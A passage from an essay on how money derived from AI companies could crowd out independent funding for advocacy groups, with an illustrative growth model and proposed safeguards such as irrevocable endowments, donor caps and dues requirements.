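The other large exception is losing control to AI systems, which would hurt owners too. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised after the offering to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and would stay under human control. He has strong reasons to pay for research on AI safety, but people who share his fear disagree about the remedy. Safety advocates published an open letter that week against Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power." Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit the company, called outside its headquarters for a ban on self-improving AI. Owners will more readily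 fund work on making AI safe than efforts to stop its development.

Work funded by owners may also leave part of the problem unaddressed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that methods for making individual AI systems follow their designers' intentions are not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

The premise therefore holds up best for demands that would cost all owners money or control.

### A model of the funding

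Challenges to AI owners could get a smaller share of all advocacy money, or they could get less money in absolute terms. To see the difference, suppose that spending by patrons whose money doesn't depend on AI starts at 100 a year and grows 3% annually, while spending by patrons with AI-derived money starts at 20 and grows 40% annually. The last two columns show what happens if independent money shrinks by 3% a year instead, as union dues might.

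| Year | AI-derived money | Independent money, growing 3% | Its share | Independent money, shrinking 3% | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 83% | 100 | 83% |
| 5 | 108 | 116 | 52% | 86 | 44% |
| 10 | 579 | 134 | 19% | 74 | 11% |

If independent money grows 3% a year, it increases by a third over ten years but falls from 83% to 19% of the total. AI-derived money overtakes it soon after the fifth year.

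These numbers are made up, and the result depends most on the assumption that AI-derived money grows 40% a year. Such growth could happen over a short period. The Anthropic founders' 80% pledge was worth about $79 billion at the last private share price, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, and about 42% more at the offering price. But ten years at 40% multiplies a sum by 29, and few fortunes grow that much. If AI-derived money grew 40% a year for three years and 10% a year after that, independent money would still be 56% of the total in year ten.

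A smaller share does the most harm where each side tries to outspend the other, as in television advertising or Alaska's votes on oil taxes. But money doesn't settle every contest, as Alex Bores's defeat showed.

Advocates can do much of their work without matching their opponents' budget. A group with 20 employees who cost $150,000 each needs $3 million a year, whether AI companies spend $30 million or $300 million. It can then read draft laws, take an employer to arbitration, or reintroduce a bill after a veto. Richer opponents can still make this work harder by hiring away the group's best lawyers or serving it with many subpoenas.

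For such a group, the amount of independent money matters more than its share. If independent money shrinks 3% a year, its share in year ten is 11% instead of 19%, which may make little practical difference. But the amount is 74 instead of 134, so the group could have to lay off almost half the people it would otherwise employ.

Inflation makes both versions worse. The Federal Reserve puts average US inflation between its last two surveys at 3.6% a year. If that continued, 134 in year ten would buy only what 94 buys now, and 74 would buy what 52 buys. Foundations that pay out a little more each year may therefore be funding less work.

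The model also assumes that no AI-derived money reaches groups that challenge AI owners. If a tenth of it did in year ten, these groups would have another 58 on top of the 134 from other sources, and AI-derived money would make up 30% of their income.

### What safeguards would have changed

Safeguards can't make AI owners want opposition, but they can protect the funding after an owner changes their mind.

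Early, irrevocable endowments can keep an organization funded when its patrons' views or budgets change. Anthropic's founders can still withdraw their pledge. If they had irrevocably given 1% of it to an independent foundation at the offering, the foundation would have had about $1.1 billion and could have spent around $56 million a year, whatever the founders later thought of its work. With an endowment, environmental groups in Brussels would not have depended on a budget that survived by one vote. The tobacco foundation had enough invested to keep operating after its main payments stopped.

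But giving early is expensive for the donor. By the earlier estimate, $10 million invested in Anthropic in 2021 could have grown to $8 billion. A $10 million endowment given to advocates that year would have provided them with about $500,000 a year. Donors can therefore always find a good reason to wait, but the longer they wait, the more they stand to lose from successful advocacy. Giving a fixed share each year would be a reasonable compromise.

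A donor can also make an irrevocable gift and keep some power over it. According to Financial Express, irrevocable proxies let Amodei vote 4.6 million Anthropic shares that belong to donor-advised funds. The money from those shares may go to charities.

Selling most of its AI shares would have reduced the OpenAI Foundation's conflict of interest but not removed it. If it had kept only 22% of its $130 billion in AI shares, like the hypothetical foundation described earlier, its expected loss from the $1 million grant in the earlier example would have been $29 million instead of $130 million. That is still 29 times the grant. The expected loss would exceed the grant unless the foundation held $1 billion or less in AI shares. Selling therefore removes most of the conflict for a small fund, but a very large one would need to get rid of nearly all its AI shares or have directors who accept the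 loss.

With a separate board, nobody deciding on the OpenAI Foundation's grants would also have been responsible for OpenAI's sales. This wouldn't have changed what the foundation owned, so separating the boards would work best combined with selling shares. Anthropic already has five trustees with no financial stake, but it hasn't put them or anyone else independent in charge of its Public Benefit Fund. Even a board independent of the company might not share the priorities of the people it meant to help, as the NAACP found with the Garland Fund.

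The founders' control of Anthropic could also end. International Business Times Australia describes a rule under which their special share disappears if, for 90 days in a row, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. The share would disappear only after a 450-day transition. This might eventually make Anthropic's board more independent of the founders, but too late for anyone who needs an organizer in the next few years.

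A rule that no donor may provide more than 20% of a group's budget would limit the damage when a donor leaves. It would have weakened Uber's influence over the Independent Drivers Guild, but the guild might never have started without Uber's money. The rule could exempt new groups for a few years while they find other donors.

The cap would need to count related donors together. Five Anthropic employees could each give 20% of a group's budget, satisfy the rule, and all stop giving if the share price collapsed or the group supported a law they disliked. The cap would also have to cover donations they make through an adviser.

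Requiring advocacy groups to raise a minimum share of their budget from member dues would give them a reason to listen to people other than donors. Public First Action said it had raised $80 million. Raising a tenth of that from $50 dues would have required 160,000 members. Recruiting that many would have been slow and costly, but members might have asked for something beyond safety rules, such as protection from layoffs.

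Collecting dues does not fully protect a group from its patrons' influence. The NAACP had dues-paying members across the country when the Garland Fund's money helped change its priorities. People who have lost their jobs are also the least able to afford dues, so a group should charge them very little and give them the same vote as everyone else.

Strictly requiring a percentage of income to come from dues can also backfire. Suppose a group with a budget of $3 million gets $900,000 from dues, $900,000 from an endowment and $300,000 from each of four donors. The endowment would need to be about $18 million, slightly less than each of Anthropic's two gifts to Public First Action in 2026. AI then cuts the group's dues by 44%, as in the union example, and two of the donors leave because their AI shares have crashed. The group still has about $2 million, while one that relied entirely on those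 two donors would have nothing. But if 30% of its income had to come from dues, it would have to turn away more than $300,000 of its remaining income. A minimum in dollars, or an average over several years, would protect members' influence without making a bad year worse.
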